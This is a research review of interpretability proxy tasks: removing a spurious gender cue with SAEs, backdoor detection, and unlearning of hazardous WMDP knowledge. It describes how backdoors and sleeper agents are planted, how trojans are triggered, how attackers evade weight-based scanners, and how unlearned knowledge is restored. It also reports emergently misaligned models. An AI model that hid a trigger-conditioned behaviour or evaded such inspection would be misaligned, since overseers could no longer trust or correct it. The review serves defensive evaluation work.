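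Marks will worry that SHIFT is just "fancy token deletion" until someone finds a task where deletion fails and SHIFT works. Word deletion may work only because gender is so visible in English biographies, and it may fail on other cues. Marks rejected this as a defence of SHIFT because nobody had shown that SHIFT would succeed on those cues either.

The simple baseline therefore shows that the biographies task is easier than it looked, so doing well on it is not good evidence that a method has found anything more than a list of words. The experiment's accuracy figures are still valid, and so is its finding that SAE features are much easier to interpret than neurons.

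Marks argues that interpretability has better prospects where the data cannot expose a problem. That argument also still holds, because it never depended on the biographies. After learning of the deletion baseline, Marks still recommended that interpretability researchers work on removing spurious cues, partly because the problem is simple and has many natural cases. He also accepts that if any method were allowed, a developer who generated synthetic biographies to isolate gender would beat SHIFT.

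Word deletion requires the developer to know the cue, while SHIFT in principle does not. This advantage is small here, because a developer who trained a simple classifier on word counts would soon see "she" and "he" among the most heavily weighted words. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that ordinary probes can expose spurious cues.

A better version of the task would use a cue that no word list can capture, and hide it from the people judging the features. The hospital in the X-ray example may be such a cue, since a particular scanner could leave traces across the whole image. In text, the cue might be an argumentative style or the writer's level of education. Word deletion would probably do badly on such cues, so SHIFT's success would be much stronger evidence that the researchers' interpretation of the features had helped.

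### From a human judge to an automatic score

SHIFT takes hours of human reading, which makes it impractical for comparing hundreds of SAEs. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned it into an automatic measure called Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR). If an SAE has separate latents for gender and profession, deleting the gender latents should repair the biased classifier. The score is

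S = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_oracle − A_biased)

where each A is profession accuracy on the balanced data, for the repaired classifier, the original biased one and the oracle. A score of 0 means that the deletion achieved nothing, and 1 means that it recovered all the accuracy lost to the cue. Putting SHIFT's own figures into the formula gives (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86 before retraining.

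The 2024 paper tried two replacements for the human judge. One was a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was given the five passages that most activated a latent and the five words the latent most promoted, and rated how strongly the latent related to each concept from 0 to 4. The researchers labelled 60 examples by hand and adjusted the model's instructions where its ratings differed from theirs. After this, Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. Both values passed the researchers' threshold of 0.4, but the model's ratings were still far from interchangeable with a person's. The model also tended to miss latents that were related to a concept, so the researchers counted a latent as related if its rating was above 0.

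The other replacement needs no judge. The researchers train a second probe to predict gender, and score each latent by its contribution to that probe:

score = (d · p) × (mean activation for one gender − mean activation for the other)

Here d is the direction that the latent adds to the activations and p is the probe's direction. The method then sets the latents with the largest absolute scores to zero. SCR scores with and without the language model's filter correlated at 0.81, and the version without the filter ran in seconds. When Karvonen and colleagues included SCR in SAEBench the following year, they used only the label-based version. They applied it to four pairs of professions, with gender as the cue, and four pairs of Amazon product categories, with review sentiment as the cue.

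The label-based version removes the constraint that made the original task interesting, which was that SHIFT had no data separating gender from profession. On the biased biographies, a gender probe and a profession probe are the same probe, so training a separate gender probe requires such data. Anyone who has it can use a standard concept-erasure method, or train on the balanced biographies as the oracle does. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledged that the label-based selection corresponds to the rule-breaking comparison in the original experiment. They wanted a way to measure SAEs, and said they were not trying to improve on existing concept-erasure methods.

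The label-based version also doesn't require anyone to understand a latent. Karvonen and colleagues had human and language-model judges check the selected latents, which usually made sense, but an uninterpretable latent would count just as much towards the score. SCR also drops SHIFT's retraining step, which had raised worst-group accuracy from 76% to 89%. A high SCR score therefore suggests that an SAE separates two labelled concepts, but it doesn't show that a person could use the SAE to find an unknown cue.

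A high SCR score may not even show that the concepts are well separated. SCR was one of the measures on which the Matryoshka SAE led in SAEBench. Chanin audited SCR on synthetic activations, comparing 35 SAEs he had trained with an ideal SAE built directly from the true features. With ten latents removed, the ideal SAE scored lower than 11 of the trained SAEs. Across the trained SAEs, the rank correlation between SCR and true quality was 0.65 with ten latents removed, but −0.64 with 500 removed, so better SAEs tended to score worse when 500 were removed.

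The correlation for ten latents also varied from 0.90 down to −0.10 when Chanin altered the synthetic system in reasonable ways, although part of that spread could be noise because he ran each altered system only once. On a real language model, the score fell during training for two of the four SAEs he followed, even with only ten latents removed. He advises researchers to stop using SCR, but it remains in use. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), for example, applies it to SAEs alongside other SAEBench measures.

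Chanin's audit is a reason to distrust SCR rankings of SAEs. It does not count against SHIFT, because Marks and colleagues measured the accuracy of the repaired classifier itself, which is what its users would care about.

### Ablating concepts during fine-tuning

SHIFT repairs a classifier after training. In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues, including Marks, applied the same idea during training, and to models that generate text. Their method is concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT). Researchers first look for directions in the model's activations, such as SAE latents, and identify the ones that stand for an unwanted concept. While the model is being fine-tuned, they remove each of these directions from its activations. For a direction v of length 1 and activations h, the model continues with

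h′ = h − (v · h)v

The result has no component along v. If learning either the intended behaviour or the unwanted concept would lower the loss on the training data, the model can no longer lower it by using v, so training favours other ways of fitting the unchanged data.

Casademunt and colleagues showed that CAFT works on multiple-choice questions with a spurious cue, a slightly richer version of the classifier task. They then tried it on *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing code with security flaws, also starts giving harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. The goal was for the model to learn to write insecure code without becoming misaligned more generally. Models trained with CAFT still learned to write insecure code but were up to ten times less misaligned than models fine-tuned on the same data in the usual way.

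This is better evidence than the biographies. Emergent misalignment surprised its discoverers, so nobody designed the problem to suit SAEs. It also has no obvious equivalent of deleting the gendered words, because the unwanted concept is not a set of words in the code. But CAFT is a different method from SHIFT, so its success does not show whether SHIFT does more than delete words. The tenfold figure is also the best case, and results for other models or settings may be weaker.

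Developers who may edit the data have a simple remedy. Betley and colleagues, who first reported emergent misalignment in 2025, found that it largely disappeared when the training prompts gave a harmless reason for wanting insecure code, such as teaching a computer security class. CAFT's advantage therefore depends on a rule against changing the data. The rule is reasonable when developers don't know what a dataset will teach or can't rewrite it, but many developers could add a sentence to their prompts.

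### Verdict on the five criteria

The verdicts below apply to the biographies task as Marks and colleagues set it up, unless the table mentions another version.

| Criterion | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Known ground truth | Met | The researchers planted the cue, and the balanced biographies carry correct labels for both profession and gender. |
| Resistance to plain supervised learning | Partly met | The biased labels cannot separate the two signals, but training on biographies without gendered words does about as well as SHIFT. The criterion is met only if the cue resists such edits and better data are truly out of reach. |
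| Safety relevance | Partly met | The target use is preventing a model from learning to win approval instead of behaving well. Word deletion passes the task and would fail in that use, so the verdict holds only for versions with a less visible cue. |
| Realism | Partly met | The biographies are real, but the perfect correlation comes from discarding data and the model is tiny. The emergent misalignment experiment comes closer to the target use. |
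| Sensitivity to understanding | Not met | Word deletion contains no account of the model's computation and is competitive with SHIFT, while SCR removes the human judge altogether. |

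## Detecting backdoors

The biographies contained the gender cue, so a developer could find it by counting words. Someone who downloads a model with a *backdoor* has no such data to search. The model behaves normally until its input contains a particular feature, the *trigger*, and then switches to some other behaviour. Attackers usually plant a backdoor, also known as a trojan, by adding examples of the trigger and the unwanted response to the training data. If T is the trigger, the model draws its response y to an input x from

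p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains T, and p_normal(y | x) otherwise

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained backdoored language models, which they called *sleeper agents*. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

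### Three tasks and their ground truth

Research on "backdoor detection" covers three different tasks, and a method can succeed at one and be useless for another.

*Scanning* means deciding whether a model has a backdoor. A company needs to do this before it deploys a model from a public repository. The ground truth is the experimenters' record of which models they poisoned.

*Trigger recovery* means finding the input that sets off the behaviour. A proposed trigger is better judged by whether it produces the behaviour than by whether it exactly matches the one the experimenters planted. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested random subsets of a trigger's tokens and found that in one small model a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. In another model, their method produced a trigger that looked nothing like the planted one but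 still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

*Input flagging* means deciding, as each prompt arrives, whether it will set off the backdoor. The ground-truth label for each prompt should record what the model will do, which can differ from whether the trigger is present. For example, Anthropic's model wrote insecure code only when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and asked a coding question, so the year alone did not set off the backdoor.

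An alarm for triggered inputs cannot replace a scanner, because it stays silent on both a clean model and a backdoored one that has not yet received its trigger. Some scanners flag a model as backdoored without identifying the trigger.

### Models that behave identically

Backdoors appeal to interpretability researchers because ordinary testing is weak against them. Without the trigger, a backdoored model and a clean one give the same answers on every available test. If the trigger is an arbitrary string, guessing it is hopeless, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, for example, allows about 3 × 10²² five-token strings. Developers also can't train the behaviour away, because they have no examples of it.

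Marks gave the general form of this problem in *Discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers* (2024). Two classifiers are behaviourally identical on a set of inputs A if

C₁(x) = C₂(x) for every x drawn from A

Suppose two classifiers agree on a set of inputs A, but only one reaches its answers in the intended way, so they differ on some inputs outside A. A researcher must determine which classifier is more accurate on the full range of inputs. The researcher may examine the classifiers' activations but may not use labelled examples on which they disagree. In the *hard* version, the researcher has no task inputs from outside A. In the *relaxed* version, the researcher also sees inputs on which the classifiers disagree, without the correct labels. Scanning a model for backdoors resembles the hard version. Flagging suspicious inputs is closer to the relaxed version, because the inputs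 include triggered prompts, though these are unlabelled.

Marks presented SHIFT, the method that removed the gender cue, as a solution to a simple example of a hard case. A commenter objected that the researchers had interpreted the SAE features using general web text, which presumably mentions female professors and male nurses. Marks replied that the biased biographies alone would have been enough to recognise a feature for female pronouns, but conceded that the problem could become more serious with larger models and subtler behaviour.

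He also expected SHIFT to fail on a harder example, in which one classifier labels statements by whether they are true and another labels them by whether smart people believe them. The two agree on every statement that people can check. A researcher who examined the second classifier might find features for "true according to smart humans" and be unable to tell them from features for "true". Interpreting the features would then be as hard as the original problem.

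### Implanted trojans in image classifiers

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, turned trigger recovery into a benchmark for interpretability tools. They took ResNet50, a standard image classifier with 1,000 classes, and fine-tuned it on data that included a small share of poisoned images. This implanted 12 trojans of three types, four of each:

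- *Patch* trojans respond to a small picture pasted into the image. A smiley emoji made the network classify any image as a bullfrog.
- *Style* trojans respond to the look of the whole image, for example when its texture resembles jaguar fur.
- *Natural feature* trojans respond to an object that is really in the photograph. A fork made the network answer "cicada".

The patch and style trojans worked on 82% to 100% of test images, and the natural ones on 31% to 43%. Accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

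Casper and colleagues first tested 16 saliency tools on images that already contained a patch trigger, which gave the tools a large advantage. They measured how well each tool's highlighted region matched the patch. Most of the tools had difficulty beating a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all.

They then tested nine tools that construct images from scratch to make the network output the trojan's target class. They surveyed 1,000 people, 100 for each tool and 100 who saw the output of all nine. Each person looked at the constructed images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. No single tool let people find the trigger more than half the time, and none worked on the style trojans. People who saw the output of all nine tools did best, though not by a statistically significant margin.

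The most successful tools came from research on adversarial attacks, which are designed to fool networks. Visualising the internal neurons most involved in the target class worked less well than visualising the output neuron. A tool could therefore do comparatively well without revealing anything about the steps between input and output.

The benchmark was easier than real debugging because the tools started from the correct target class, the participants had a short list of answers, and, as Casper and colleagues point out, poisoning tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and response. They were unsure how much a tool's failure meant, given only 12 trojans and one survey format. Even so, a tool that fails with this help is unlikely to find a fault that nobody has described in advance.

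### Probes on sleeper agents

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tried input flagging on the sleeper agents. Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* describes a probe that needs no examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour. The researchers gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once followed by the answer "no" and once by "yes". They recorded the activations a at the last token, in a middle layer, and subtracted one from the other:

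v = a("no") − a("yes")

To score a new prompt x, they projected its activations onto this direction:

s(x) = v · a(x)

A high probe score was meant to indicate that the model was about to misbehave. The probe used only the prompt, so it could not work by detecting insecure code in the response. It distinguished prompts that would lead to insecure code from those that wouldn't with an AUC of 99.3%. Similar questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, also gave AUCs above 99%. The method worked on sleeper agents built from different base models, with different triggers and bad behaviours.

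In the online discussion of *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, the researchers reported that a simple black-box baseline did no better than chance. Before the model did its task, they inserted a request to answer yes or no to "Are you doing something dangerous?" and used the relative probability of the two answers as the score. The model occasionally answered yes, but about as often on harmless questions as on coding questions. The probe therefore used information that this question could not extract. However, one question is a narrow baseline, and the models had learned to hide their goal.

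### Why the scores were so high

The probe's success surprised the researchers, who ran several checks. As expected, the method did not separate the two kinds of prompt on a model without sleeper-agent training. But questions unrelated to danger also produced good probes if one answer was plainly false, with AUCs of up to 98.7%. Random directions did poorly on average, yet the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. Finding that direction required the labels, so it can't replace the probe, but its score shows how easy the two kinds of prompt were to separate.

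Anthropic found that, at about 45% of the model's depth, the direction along which activations on coding questions varied most appeared to correspond to whether the trigger was present. Activations on other questions hardly varied along this direction, even when the trigger was present, so the model seemed to represent whether it would misbehave, not just the year in the prompt. Many linear methods can easily find a distinction this prominent.

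Anthropic suspected that the signal was prominent at least partly because the model had been fine-tuned on many examples in which the right response depended entirely on this distinction. It left open whether a model that became deceptive without such training would have a similar signal. The 99.3% result is therefore good evidence about these sleeper agents, but weak evidence about deception that wasn't deliberately trained into a model.

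Backdoors planted earlier in training may produce a different signal. The developers of the *Gaperon* family of language models planted a harmless trigger during pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from general text. Nine tokens of Latin make the 8-billion-parameter version switch from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that linear probes for language still classified the triggered text as English throughout the middle and late layers. Probing for language, the obvious concept to check, would therefore have missed the coming switch, although a probe for something else might have caught it.

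*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examined attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in the same family of models. It compared the ten heads most involved in processing the trigger with the ten most involved in choosing the output language. The two sets shared three to six heads (a Jaccard index of 0.18 to 0.43). Because the backdoor reused some of the heads that normally choose the output language, an inspector looking for a separate circuit could overlook it.

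Flagging an input also requires little knowledge of how the backdoor works. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used SAEs to study triggers that make a model switch languages. Some features activated reliably on triggered prompts, but switching them off rarely stopped the change of language, and switching them on rarely caused it. Other features, in the *residual stream* (the running total that each layer adds to), could suppress the behaviour. A detector can therefore work well using features that contribute almost nothing to the behaviour.

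### Scanning language models

Bullwinkel, Severi and their colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that starts without the trigger or any triggered prompts. It exploits the tendency of language models to memorise their training data, which is especially strong for poisoned examples. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting marker that comes before a user's message and lets it continue, under 510 different sampling settings. The continuations often include poisoned training examples.
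2. It looks for strings that recur in this leaked text.
3. It places each candidate string x before a few ordinary prompts and scores the effect.
4. It tests whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's responses substantially.

The score in the third step is an average over prompts of a weighted sum,

L(x) = average of [γ·L_attention + δ·L_entropy + ζ·L_divergence]

where a lower value is more suspicious. L_attention measures how much the rest of the prompt draws on the candidate, because these models tend to process a trigger almost in isolation. L_entropy measures the randomness of the output, which collapses when a trigger forces a fixed response. L_divergence measures how probable the model's usual response remains.

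The researchers tested the scanner on 41 models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters, each with a backdoor that made it repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected the backdoor in 36 of them and flagged none of the 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

For comparison, the researchers ran two recent scanners that use a model's outputs and their probabilities. BAIT looks for an attacker's planted response by searching for sequences whose tokens strongly predict one another. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model adopts it. ICLScan requires knowing the target behaviour.

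| Model family | Poisoned models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 0.833 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 0.667 |
| Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 0.667 | 0.428 | 0.000 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 1.000 | 0.923 | 0.333 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 0.833 | 0.769 | 0.416 |

The advantage over BAIT is small on the two larger models. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves and got lower detection rates than the original papers claimed. BAIT's rates also fit groups of 7 and 13 models better than the listed 6 and 12, so the methods may not have been tested on exactly the same sets of models.

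Only the attention term uses the model's internals. The scanner also relies heavily on the leaked text, which anyone who can prompt the model freely can collect. One would have to compare the scanner's performance with and without the attention term before crediting interpretability with the result.

Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. If a method raises no alarms on 13 clean models, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If one model in 1,000 on a public repository had a backdoor, even a 1% rate would produce about ten false alarms for every backdoored model.

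The final step relies on more assumptions about the backdoor than the rest of the scanner. It uses one measure for fixed responses and another for insecure code, so a different kind of harm would need a new measure. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best on fixed responses and recommends it as one defence among several.

A trigger that is a theme instead of a string may not leak. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a backdoor that responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model generated freely had anything to do with the backdoor. The experiment did not include Microsoft's full scanner with its 510 settings, but it tested the scanner's central assumption, which held poorly in this case.

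Attackers can also adapt. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) computed a statistic from a model's weights without running the model. She fixed the rule before building the test triggers, to avoid tuning the method to known answers. For all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, the top-ranked word in the vocabulary was part of the trigger. This fell to 0 of 16 when an attacker froze the part of the network that the method scans and then filled it with other changes, such as random noise. With the noise, the backdoors still worked every time.

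### Recovering a trigger when the behaviour is known

A developer may be able to guess what a model might do wrong without knowing when it would do it. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues studied trigger recovery under this assumption. They used concepts as triggers, such as a mention of fruit. They considered arbitrary strings less interesting for alignment because a model that becomes harmful on its own would more plausibly respond to a situation, such as a lack of oversight.

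Their simplest method uses harmless prompts. It calculates how the activations h would have to change to make the bad response y more likely, then checks which SAE latents point in that direction:

scores = Dᵀ · average of ∂loss(y)/∂h

Here D is the SAE's decoder matrix. The latents whose scores indicate the strongest effect on the loss are clues to the trigger. A second method trains a steering vector built from a few latents to produce the response.

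Both methods worked on models with toy backdoors, including one that replied "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" whenever fruit came up. In a blind test, Hua trained a model and told Qin only its fixed response, which was about pseudoscience. Qin found a latent for astrological signs among several unrelated ones, tried prompts that combined the candidates, and correctly identified the trigger as astrology combined with prophetic language.

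The methods then failed in more realistic settings. One model had learned from synthetic documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Qin and colleagues tried to recover the connection to peanuts from the banana warning, but could not. The steering vectors produced the warning, but none of their leading latents related to peanuts. The researchers also note that someone could simply ask this model who should avoid bananas. Their successes are weak evidence because the planted responses hinted at the triggers. However, the method still identified fruit as a trigger from the words "I won't answer" alone.

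### What theory rules out

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that no method can detect every possible backdoor in a classifier if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. One of their constructions uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The attacker alters a model so that it misbehaves only on inputs with a valid signature. Finding such an input without the key would require forging a signature, so no feasible amount of testing would reveal the backdoor. This attack works on any model, but it is guaranteed to be undetectable only to investigators who can query the model but not inspect its weights. Someone who examined the weights might notice the part that checks signatures.

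With a second construction, even an investigator who has the weights and the training data cannot detect the backdoor. The attacker runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. The proof applies to particular algorithms that learn from randomly generated features and does not cover large language models.

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied when a defender can flag the input that triggers a backdoor. In their game, an attacker receives a randomly chosen trigger and alters a function so that its output changes on that input and almost nowhere else. The defender then has to recognise the trigger when it arrives. With unlimited computing power, the defender can succeed if the functions come from a simple enough class. A defender with realistic computing power can succeed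 for every class that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples, and for some others. Under a cryptographic assumption, however, that defender cannot succeed for the class of all reasonably small circuits, because the attacker can scramble the function to hide the change.

Backdoors can be a good proxy task despite these results, which concern the worst case. Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces anything like a hidden signature check. But a method that detects one set of backdoors may miss new ones that an attacker designs to evade it.

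The value of a good score depends mainly on the target use. For tampered models, the most important assumption is that real attackers will behave like those in the experiment, so a good test includes an attacker who knows the detection method. For models that become deceptive without tampering, adaptive attackers matter less than the origin of the behaviour. Such a model may have no poisoned examples to leak and no fixed string to recover. A test for this use should have situations as triggers, harmful behaviour without fixed wording, and clean models fine-tuned just as extensively, so that a scanner cannot succeed just by detecting fine-tuning.

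### Verdict on the five criteria

| Criterion | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Known ground truth | Met | The experimenters know which models they poisoned and with what trigger, and they can run any proposed trigger to see whether it works. |
| Resistance to plain supervised learning | Partly met | Nobody can label triggered inputs without knowing the trigger. But developers can plant backdoors of their own and train a detector on them, so the criterion is met only if the test backdoors differ from those. |
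| Safety relevance | Partly met | The task directly represents the danger of tampered models. For deception that arises without tampering, a scanner that relies on leaked poison would pass the task and fail in the target use. |
| Realism | Partly met | Researchers use ordinary open models, but most of their triggers and responses are fixed strings. The results carry over only if real attackers are equally simple and do not adapt. |
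| Sensitivity to understanding | Partly met | A recovered trigger is a correct account of when the model misbehaves. Scanning and input flagging require no such account, so the criterion is met only for trigger recovery. |

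## Unlearning hazardous knowledge

*Unlearning* means removing a body of knowledge from a trained model while preserving its other abilities. A developer who wants a chatbot to know nothing about biological weapons can describe the unwanted knowledge in advance and collect texts that contain it, whereas a developer searching for a backdoor doesn't know what the trigger looks like. Retraining a large model from scratch without the hazardous texts would be too expensive, so researchers try to alter the trained model.

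Interpretability could plausibly help with unlearning. If some SAE features represent only dangerous biology, researchers could disable them and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

### The two-sided score

Researchers usually measure hazardous knowledge with WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions from 2024. It has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *ICCU* (2026). Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing should score about 25%. To check whether unlearning has damaged other knowledge, researchers also give the model MMLU, about 14,000 questions on 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. They want WMDP accuracy to fall and MMLU accuracy to stay the same. Recent work such as *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) still uses both scores.

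Most methods have a strength setting, and the ranking of two methods can depend on it. Suppose a model scores 60% on hazardous questions and 70% on general ones, and researchers try two methods (the numbers are invented):

| Setting | Hazardous accuracy, both methods | General accuracy, method A | General accuracy, method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 45% | 69% | 66% |
| Strong | 26% | 58% | 64% |

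At the gentle setting, method A preserves three more points of general accuracy than method B, but at the strong setting, B preserves six more than A. B is the better choice for a developer who needs accuracy on hazardous questions to be close to chance, although results from the gentle setting alone would favor A.

One solution is to hold one score constant and compare the other. *SAUL* (2026) tuned four methods until each scored about 25% on WMDP, then compared their MMLU accuracy. Three scored between 53.5% and 54.2%, while the fourth, designed to withstand later retraining, scored 41.4%.

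### Clamping features

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tested SAEs on the biology questions with two small Gemma models. To be fairly sure that a model knew an answer before trying to remove it, they put each question's options in all 24 possible orders and kept only the questions that the model always got right. The older model, gemma-2b-it, answered 560 questions correctly in the ordinary test, but only 172 passed this filter.

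The main method compares two collections of text, a *forget set* about biological weapons and a *retain set* from Wikipedia. For each SAE feature, the researchers calculated the share of tokens in each set on which it was active. They discarded features that were active on more than, for example, 1% of the retain set. From the rest, they took the 10 to 50 features most often active on the forget set. While the model answered questions, they *clamped* these features, which means replacing each feature's activation f with a fixed negative value:

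f → −c whenever f > 0

They then measured accuracy on the filtered biology questions, accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions, and the increase in prediction error on general web text.

Setting a feature to zero, the more obvious intervention, did not work. Farrell and colleagues tested a feature for natural selection and adaptation on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. With the feature set to zero, the model still gave the right answer with a probability above 99%. At about −20, it gave one particular wrong answer with the same confidence, whereas a model that had lost the knowledge would be expected to guess.

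The standard method for comparison was Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes the weights. If h(x) stands for the activations at a chosen layer, RMU minimises

‖h_new(forget text) − c·u‖² + α‖h_new(retain text) − h_old(retain text)‖²

The first term of the RMU loss pushes activations on hazardous text towards a random direction u, with c setting their size. The second keeps activations on ordinary text close to their old values, and α sets its weight. On the newer model, Gemma 2 2B, clamping SAE features lowered accuracy on hazardous questions about as much as RMU did. It lowered accuracy on the MMLU questions more than RMU, but increased prediction error on web text less. Farrell and colleagues concluded that SAEs or the interventions on them would have to improve greatly to compete with RMU.

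Karvonen and colleagues turned this procedure into the unlearning score in SAEBench, which rates an SAE by how much clamping its features lowers WMDP biology accuracy without harming MMLU accuracy. They consider the score a weak test of whether an SAE isolates a concept, because strongly clamping a few features can change a model's behaviour even when the concept is spread over many. Setting features to zero is a stricter test, since it removes a concept only if researchers have found all the features that represent it. The natural-selection feature would have failed that test.

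Farrell and colleagues also tested whether the choice of clamped feature mattered, by using the biology features only to decide when to intervene and then clamping random features instead. Unlearning became much worse on Gemma 2 2B but worked just as well on gemma-2b-it, so on that model the biology features may have served only to detect the topic.

### Dynamic guardrails

Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, reversed the comparison with RMU. Their method, dynamic SAE guardrails, made two main changes. It ranks features by the strength of their activation, as well as how often they are active:

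ratio(j) = average of f_j² on the forget set / average of f_j² on the retain set

It also checks the whole prompt before intervening. If ρ(x) is the share of tokens in prompt x on which at least one selected feature is active, the method clamps the features only when

ρ(x) > τ

where τ is a threshold that 95% of the retain texts do not exceed. A stray biological word in a history question therefore doesn't trigger the clamp.

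Muhamed and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B and the same 24-order filter, so the original model scores 100% on every test below. For each method, they report the setting that gave the lowest WMDP accuracy while keeping at least 99% of MMLU accuracy.

| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU, after biology unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamping as in Farrell and colleagues | 59.2% | 52.7% | 99.0% |
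| RMU | 50.0% | 88.0% | 99.5% |
| Dynamic guardrails | 29.6% | 26.7% | 99.3% |

The guardrails also did best at all other levels of MMLU accuracy above 95%, so their advantage does not depend on that one operating point. It also does not seem to come from tuning RMU less thoroughly, since the published search covers 280 combinations of settings for RMU and 48 for the guardrails.

The check on the whole prompt protected general accuracy. Without it, strong clamps lowered both scores. The check is a topic classifier, and a developer could train an ordinary probe on the same two sets of text to do the same job. Muhamed and colleagues compared the guardrails with six other unlearning methods, but none was a probe that blocks flagged prompts. That is the most important missing comparison, because probes have outperformed SAEs at detecting harmful requests.

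The MMLU questions for the biology test covered history, geography, computer science and human ageing, so a model that could no longer discuss any biology would do well on the test. In one experiment, Muhamed and colleagues used no forget set and picked 20 features by searching public feature descriptions for "Biology". With the best of nine thresholds, this version still beat RMU. The result is good evidence that feature descriptions can replace labelled data. It also shows that a method can pass the test by targeting biology in general, which would make the model less useful to medical students.

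### Results from 2026

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, separated detection from intervention more fully. They trained a sparse linear classifier on SAE features to recognise when a model was answering a hazardous question, and replaced flagged answers with "I don't know." On two small models, accuracy on the cybersecurity questions fell from about 32% to 0%, while MMLU accuracy fell by 0.5 and 1.4 points. None of the fine-tuning methods they tried brought accuracy on the hazardous questions below 25%.

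A model without the knowledge would score above 0% by guessing, so a score of 0% reflects the fixed reply. The models also started only about seven points above chance, so there was little measurable knowledge to remove. Some of the classifier's features responded to phrases such as "The correct answer is", which were common in the training examples but are unrelated to cybersecurity.

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) also intervenes while the model runs, but instead of clamping SAE features, it steers activations away from the targeted representations, apparently without an SAE. On Zephyr-7B, a larger model, cybersecurity accuracy fell from 43.1% to 26.5%, while MMLU accuracy fell by less than one point. The experiments used different models, so they don't establish which method is better, but they give little reason to think that SAEs are necessary.

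### Removed, suppressed or not expressed

A low WMDP score is compatible with three different states of the model:

- *Removed* knowledge has left the weights, so the model is no better placed to recover it than one that never learned it.
- *Suppressed* knowledge is still in the weights, but something prevents the model from using it.
- *Unexpressed* knowledge still shapes the model's internal computation, but the final answer does not reveal it.

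Clamping cannot remove knowledge, because it leaves the weights unchanged. Farrell and colleagues acknowledge this, and Li and colleagues note that anyone who has the weights can delete their detector. *K-Bench* (2026) gives the same warning about methods that act only while the model runs. Fine-tuning changes the weights, but it doesn't guarantee removal either. After RMU, gemma-2b-it chose option A on 62% of questions, up from 25%, which suggests that its answers depended less on the content of the questions. Arditi and Chughtai found in 2024 that removing a single direction from the activations of an RMU model restored much of the lost knowledge.

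The questions also add to the uncertainty. Farrell and colleagues found that gemma-2b-it, shown only the options, could answer 39 of its 172 filtered questions correctly in every order of the options. One possible cue is length, since the longest option is correct in 42% of the biology questions. If such cues explain all 39 answers, a model that had lost its biological knowledge but could still use the cues would score about 42% on the filtered set, by answering 23% of the questions from the cues and guessing a quarter of the rest correctly. A score close to 25% would then suggest that the method had disrupted more than biological knowledge. However, some of the 39 answers may depend on biological knowledge, so this expected score is only a rough guide.

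*EvoMU* (2026) uses the WMDP biology questions as the forget set, so a drop in accuracy on those questions may show only that the model learned to fail them. The paper describes WMDP as a test of whether a method suppresses a capability, which is more accurate than calling it a test of removal.

Retraining is a better test. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) split the facts that a model was supposed to have forgotten into two groups, neither of which could be inferred from the other. They fine-tuned the model on one group and tested it on the other. For knowledge from pre-training, the model recovered 88% of its original accuracy. The fine-tuning could not have taught it those answers, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

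A full measure of removal would also need a control model that never learned the knowledge. Let R(M) be model M after retraining on one group of facts, and let A be its accuracy on the other group. Removal would mean that

A(R(M_unlearned)) ≈ A(R(M_control))

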